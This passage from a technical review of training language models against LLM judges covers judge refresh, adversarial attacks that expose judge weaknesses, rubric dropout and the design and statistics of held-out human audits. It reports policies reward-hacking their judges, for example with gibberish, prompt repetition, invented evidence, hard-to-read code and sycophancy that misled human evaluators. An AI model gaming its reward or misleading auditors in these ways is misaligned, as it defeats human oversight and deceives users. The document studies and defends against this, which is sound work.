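Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setting. The average scores of the judge and the gold judge moved closer together from round to round. But when Wolf and colleagues compared the full score distributions, the mismatch grew again in every round once the policy had moved far enough.

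Further rounds are not guaranteed to remove the rest. A judge is stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy trained against it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable judge only under strict conditions, including that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a different trick the most rewarding one. Even a stable judge could be wrong. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that judge and policy may settle into a new, better hidden form of exploitation.

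### How judges do on newer models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly pairwise judges go out of date. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model to a competition mathematics problem. The old answers came from weaker models, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the new answers from stronger, mostly more recent models, which solved 42 to 50%. The judges had 8 or 24 billion parameters and reasoned before each verdict.

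Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models with three methods. In all nine combinations, a judge trained on old answers was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on new answers than on old ones. Training on new answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table covers the judges trained with DPO. For each base model, it shows accuracy in points relative to the old judge's accuracy on old answers, calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

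| Judge | Tested on | Trained on old answers | Trained on new answers | Trained on old, then new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | old answers | 0 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| | new answers | −5.5 | +1.5 | −2.2 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | old answers | 0 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| | new answers | −1.6 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | old answers | 0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| | new answers | −3.2 | +1.2 | −2.5 |

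Judges trained only on new answers still did fairly well on old ones. The two smaller judges slightly outperformed the old judges on the old answers, and the largest lost 2.3 points.

The last column shows the results of continual training, in which the old judge trains further on new answers. On new answers, the continually trained Mistral judge was only 0.7 points better than the old judge, compared with 4.4 points for a fresh one, and the Ministral judge hardly improved. These figures suggest that a fresh judge keeps much of its advantage, although Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training removes most of it. One difference they report would, as they define it, put continual training nearly level with fresh training for these two models. But that definition contradicts their other figures, and all the figures agree if the difference is instead the gain over the old judge. Starting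 each new judge from the pretrained model, as Wolf and colleagues did, therefore looks safer.

A refresh also needs new prompts. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they had not trained on than on questions they had, by as much as 10.2 points, even though the answers to both were new.

Singh and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these judges. Answers from a stronger model differ from old answers in many ordinary ways, but they were not selected for fooling the judge. A judge could lose considerably more accuracy when a policy is trained against it.

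### Retraining on known exploits

Developers can also choose retraining data that targets exploits. Baldo and colleagues did this in clinical counseling with a pointwise judge of unpublished size. While training a 35-billion-parameter policy, they had a language model list the undesirable habits that the judge seemed to reward, such as stacking several questions in one reply. They then built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits and the preferred reply showed none. They retrained the judge on these pairs and its original 30,000 or so.

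A policy trained against the retrained judge still overoptimized, as measured by a counseling benchmark, but it picked up mostly different habits than before. The judge's static accuracy was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so that metric did not reveal any change in the judge.

This is evidence against correcting a judge once and then leaving it unchanged, but it doesn't fully test periodic refresh. Clinicians did not label the new pairs. The preferred replies had to score in the old judge's top quarter, so any bias missing from the list of habits could have passed into the new judge.

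Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for exploits before the policy finds them. They train a separate attacker, a language model of 8 billion parameters, to write answers that one pointwise judge scores highly and another scores very low:

attacker's reward = target judge's score − λ · second judge's score

The attacker receives this reward only when the target judge scores its answer above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise, it gets a large penalty. Disagreement between two 8-billion-parameter judges was almost uncorrelated with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers.

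The method also worked on much larger judges. A 27-billion-parameter judge gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter judge accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a 340-billion-parameter judge rewarded answers without punctuation. Human raters confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 79 to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the judge.

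Bukharin and colleagues repaired an 8-billion-parameter judge by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with the attacker's answer as the rejected one, and training a new judge from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary judge. In the experiment with a gold judge, the best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline in quality. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too alike.

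The repair tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. It can also miss errors that both judges share, because these produce no disagreement and the attacker gets no reward for finding them. The attack failed after two rounds, which shows that the judge resists this attacker, but the judge may still have exploitable errors.

### How often to refresh

A short interval leaves the policy less time to exploit each judge, but costs more. Suppose a developer has N comparisons to spend over K equal rounds and trains a new judge on all the data so far in each round. The judges then process

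N(K + 1)/2 comparisons in total

If 4,000 comparisons are split evenly across rounds, and each round retrains the judge on all the comparisons collected so far, four rounds require processing 10,000 comparisons in total and forty rounds require 82,000. Retraining the policy from its original checkpoint each round adds more computation.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the judge slightly after every batch of 64 comparisons. Their pointwise judge and their policy each had about 9 billion parameters, and a much larger model stood in for human labelers. They also tried retraining from scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, and say that shorter intervals improve results but take too much compute. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their full method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Frequent updating accounts for only part of that gain,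 because the method also included a measure of the judge's uncertainty and a rule for choosing informative pairs to label.

Frequent updates alone did not keep training stable. Performance collapsed partway through training with earlier methods of this kind, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reward signal. They don't say whether exploitation caused the collapse. The same model supplied the labels and measured the results, so the experiment could not have revealed an exploit that worked on the labeler.

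*Cooper* (2025) reports a more direct comparison on mathematics. With a fixed reward model, accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120 while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58%. Rewards from a rule-based check also gave steady improvement, so a developer could have trained on this task without a judge.

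The data used in each update matters as well as the timing. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the judge once for every two policy updates, using a mix of the original preference data and comparisons between the latest policy's answers and the previous one's. When the judge trained only on the original data, with labels from its own earlier version, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on Arena-Hard. The judge's test results hardly changed, so, as in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, static accuracy did not show whether an update had helped.

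No published experiment seems to have measured how exploitation changes when only the interval between judge refreshes varies. The right interval may be short, since in Lyu and colleagues' work on contentless answers, blocking the first trick a policy exploited sometimes delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

Baldo and colleagues came closest to that pace by leaving the judge alone and correcting its reward every five steps:

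reward = judge's score − 0.5 · number of listed habits in the reply

At each update, a large language model read 32 recent replies and could add one habit to the list of those to penalize. A second model checked every reply against the list. Late in training, the policy averaged 3.84 on the counseling benchmark's six-point scale, compared with 3.39 when it trained on the judge's score alone. Even this method penalizes a habit only after it appears. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until the list included a penalty for it.

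### Varying the criteria at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make the reward harder to exploit without new labels. Their pointwise judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against a list of criteria, about 30 per prompt on average. At every training step, the method ignores a random 30 to 50% of the criteria when calculating the reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

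Varying the criteria between training steps, unlike refreshing the judge, leaves the judge and its errors unchanged. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts vague answers as "well organized," it will still do so whenever that criterion is in use. But no single criterion is certain to be in use at a given step.

On average, dropping a fraction f of the criteria shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO's normalization removes that effect. What remains is noise. If δₖ is an answer's lead over its group on criterion k, and wₖ is that criterion's weight, then

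variance of the total lead = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ² δₖ²

With f = 0.5 and equal weights of 1, an answer that leads by 0.5 on one criterion has the same total lead as an answer that leads by 0.1 on each of five. After dropout, the first lead has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the second 0.11. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a less consistent reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

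The trained policies had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600, on prompts from separate benchmarks.

| Criteria dropped | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Criteria dropout slowed the decline in the gold score but did not stop it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

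Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons.

The smaller gains are uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, which they trained twice with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the three-point gain in the first run did not recur in the second. The seven-point gain on science questions is more than twice as large, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

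## Held-out human audits

A held-out audit checks a policy's answers against human judgments or ground truth that are never used in the training reward. Developers need one because the judge's score can keep rising while the answers get worse, and a stronger model used as the check may share the judge's errors.

### What keeps an audit held out

A human audit stays held out only if nobody uses its labels as reward or to tune the judge, whether by retraining it or rewording its instructions. Using audit labels to update a judge may be worthwhile, but the next audit then needs new prompts and labels.

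An audit also stops being held out if the developer uses it too often. Suppose ten saved versions of a policy are equally good, and the developer audits each with 200 comparisons and keeps the one with the highest win rate. Each result has a random error of about 3.5 percentage points, so on average the winner will look about 5.4 points better than it is.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe this problem for test data in general, and they list checking a stopping condition among its causes. Their remedies limit how much the analyst learns from each look. If one use of a fresh audit set would mislead the developer with probability at most β, then after k earlier pass-or-fail results from the same set, the probability is at most

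2^k · β

If β is 1 in 10,000, five earlier results raise the limit to 32 in 10,000. Reporting exact win rates and showing the developer individual answers would reveal much more and raise the limit accordingly.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, applied a similar rule to a system in which language models rewrite prompts to raise a judge's score. The system splits the test cases once and releases only the overall pass rate on the held-out part. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, which suggests real improvement. Most of the other holdouts had four to eight cases, so a single case could shift the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi concedes that these small holdouts could reveal little beyond gross failure.

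An audit detects exploitation but does not prevent it. The policy keeps learning whatever the judge rewards until someone stops the run, returns to an earlier version or repairs the judge. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with a GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway and later rolled it back.

### A workable design

An audit could run as follows:

1. The developer draws prompts that neither the policy nor the judge has trained on.
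2. The current policy and the starting policy each answer every prompt.
3. Software hides which policy wrote which answer and shuffles their order.
4. Auditors look up the factual claims, note any errors, and then pick the better answer.
5. The developer reports the win rate for all pairs and for pairs of similar length, along with the average length of each policy's answers.

The starting policy is a useful opponent because it never changes. Matching on length shows whether the current policy wins only by writing more.

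Exploitation should be most common among the answers the judge scores highest, so the audit should include extra pairs from that group. The developer must then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 100 of 200 pairs come from the tenth of prompts where the judge scored the current policy highest, and the other 100 come from the rest. If the current policy wins 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, the raw average is 50%, but the estimate for all prompts is

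0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60% = 58%

The 40% is the warning sign, and a plain random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 such pairs. The drawback is that the overall estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 3.5.

Auditors should note the errors in each answer before choosing between them, because reasons given afterwards are weak evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 paid online participants compare chatbot answers, then secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the rejected answer. The 91% isn't an error rate for their original choices, which may still have been sound. But participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that quick comparisons are noisy.

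Using several auditors per pair reduces this noise. In a Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. Developers should also report how often auditors agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training from human feedback, most of which leave these figures out of their methods sections.

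### How many comparisons an audit needs

With a win rate p measured on n independent comparisons, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a proportion of p = 0.5 and a sample of n = 200, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large drop but not a slow decline.

To detect a fall of size δ between two audits, the number of comparisons needed in each is about

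n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where 1.96 sets a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. A 5-point fall requires about 1,570 comparisons per audit. With only 200 per audit, the chance of detecting it is about 17%.

Comparing the two versions of the policy directly takes fewer human judgments than comparing each with the starting policy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a policy's win rate against the starting policy has fallen from 50% to 45%, it would win about 45% of comparisons with its earlier version. Testing whether this rate differs from 50% requires estimating only one win rate instead of two.

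| Fall to detect | Comparisons in each of two audits | Comparisons in one direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 10 points | 390 | 195 |
| 15 points | 175 | 90 |

The direct test shows whether the policy got worse between two points in training, but not whether it is still better than the starting policy. A developer therefore needs both the direct test and a comparison with the starting policy.

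Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends another saving: test both models on the same questions and analyze the difference on each one. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends this paired analysis as a general practice. In an audit, both versions should answer a new set of prompts, since reusing the old set would gradually make it a less independent test.

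An audit also needs more comparisons when its verdicts are related, as when three auditors judge the same pair or several prompts are versions of one another. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The paper also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In an audit, two sets of answers from the starting policy should each win about half the time, and if they clearly don't, something is wrong with the procedure.

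Auditors' mistakes also shrink the fall that an audit can measure. If they pick the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of which policy wrote it, then

measured fall = true fall × (1 − 2e)

If auditors judge 20% of comparisons wrongly (e = 0.2), a 5-point fall appears as a 3-point fall, and detecting it takes about 4,360 comparisons per audit instead of 1,570. Even 1,570 comparisons at ten minutes each take 262 hours, or 785 hours with three auditors per pair. Careful checking may still be a better use of money than adding comparisons, which cannot correct an error that most auditors make.

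Finding out that a trick exists takes far less work than measuring a small decline. If 1% of answers contain the trick, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one such answer, though the auditor still has to recognize it.

### Whether people see what the judge misses

People recognize crude exploits such as gibberish, as human raters did in the experiments with a trained attacker described earlier, but convincing errors are harder for them to spot.

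Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged answers that models wrote before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a pointwise reward model trained either on human evaluations of such arguments or on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek policy wrote Python programs and was rewarded when a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, which stood in for human checking.

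Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of them knew which version of the policy had produced an answer, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
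|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, so an audit based on approval would have recorded progress that had not happened. In the first setting, people's verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The evaluators had not become careless, since the readers used the full three minutes both before and after training and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The trained reading policy invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried.

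In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious problems they found in the original paper's training code. The reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The policy was given such a short extract that 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable from it. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the prompts.

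They reran the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model, written-out reasoning and the full passage for both policy and judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They then kept the newer model but withheld the passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing passage alone does not explain the original result.

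Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check long sources either. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes policies misleading, but it matters less for audits. The readers had the passage that the reward models lacked and still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers after training.

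The time limit probably explains much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so auditors would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. Auditors with enough time to check the source might do much better, but no published study seems to have tested this on a policy that had exploited its judge.

The questions auditors answer also matter. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a test of shopping advice, the same training made empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. An audit that asks only whether the answer was satisfying could miss all of these.

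### Expert and AI-assisted auditors

People are useful auditors if their errors differ from the judge's, even when they are less accurate overall. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions. The majority verdict of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60), so a human check added more new information than a second model did.

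An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less to gain from human raters. Lay raters were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and overall the raters scored 49.9% and the model 68.9%.

AI assistance can remove the advantage of using human raters. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, these raters were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. They did better than unassisted raters on the other questions, so overall accuracy hardly differed. The study did not assign assistance in a way that establishes cause, but Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Showing raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers improved their accuracy by 17.4 points where its suggestions were right, and by a statistically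 insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

Giving human raters evidence without a verdict looks safer. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The evidence stopped helping once raters had gained practice.

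*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unassisted reviewers had caught. These results favor giving auditors sources and search tools, and recording their verdict before they see any model's opinion. It is most important that they not see the training judge's verdict, since the audit is meant to find that judge's errors.

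### Cheaper substitutes

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of their three frontier models with those of medical and science experts. The models each scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the 100-point accuracy measure described earlier, which is within the range of agreement between human experts on similar benchmarks.

This supports using such a panel for frequent checks, but the answers in the comparison came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a judge. Agreement could be lower on answers from a policy trained to win a judge's approval, and some policies that exploited their judges also scored well with stronger ones. A human audit of a few hundred of the policy's own answers would test whether the panel agrees with people on those answers.

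A panel that uses the training judge's rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions using gpt-oss-120b, their strong pointwise judge, as the training judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the same models preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

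The rubric-free judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

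The rubric-free judges were not neutral, however, because their instructions told them to look especially for false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient might want the same, but this penalizes the style the policy had learned. The reversal shows that the verdict depends heavily on what the judges are asked, and blind human comparisons would be the natural way to find out which verdict is closer to people's own.

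**A signal for when to stop.** Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the developer then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without it:

gap = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's 100-point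 score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the weak judge's peak.

This way of choosing a stopping point takes few resources, but it misses whatever the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, although the rubric-free judges preferred the starting policy. The method also needs a written rubric, so it does not apply directly to a ranker such as PairRM.

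Developers may also try to tune a judge to agree with a small set of human labels. Wahi tuned a pointwise judge, a proprietary frontier model, to rate code quality. It matched the human scores exactly on 80% of 15 code directories, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers had scored only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labeled the other 39, so some of the disagreement may be that model's error. Fifteen labels were also too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely. Even if nobody had tuned the judge on them, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. Estimating an agreement rate of around 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 fresh labels,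 and they should cover the current policy's answers.
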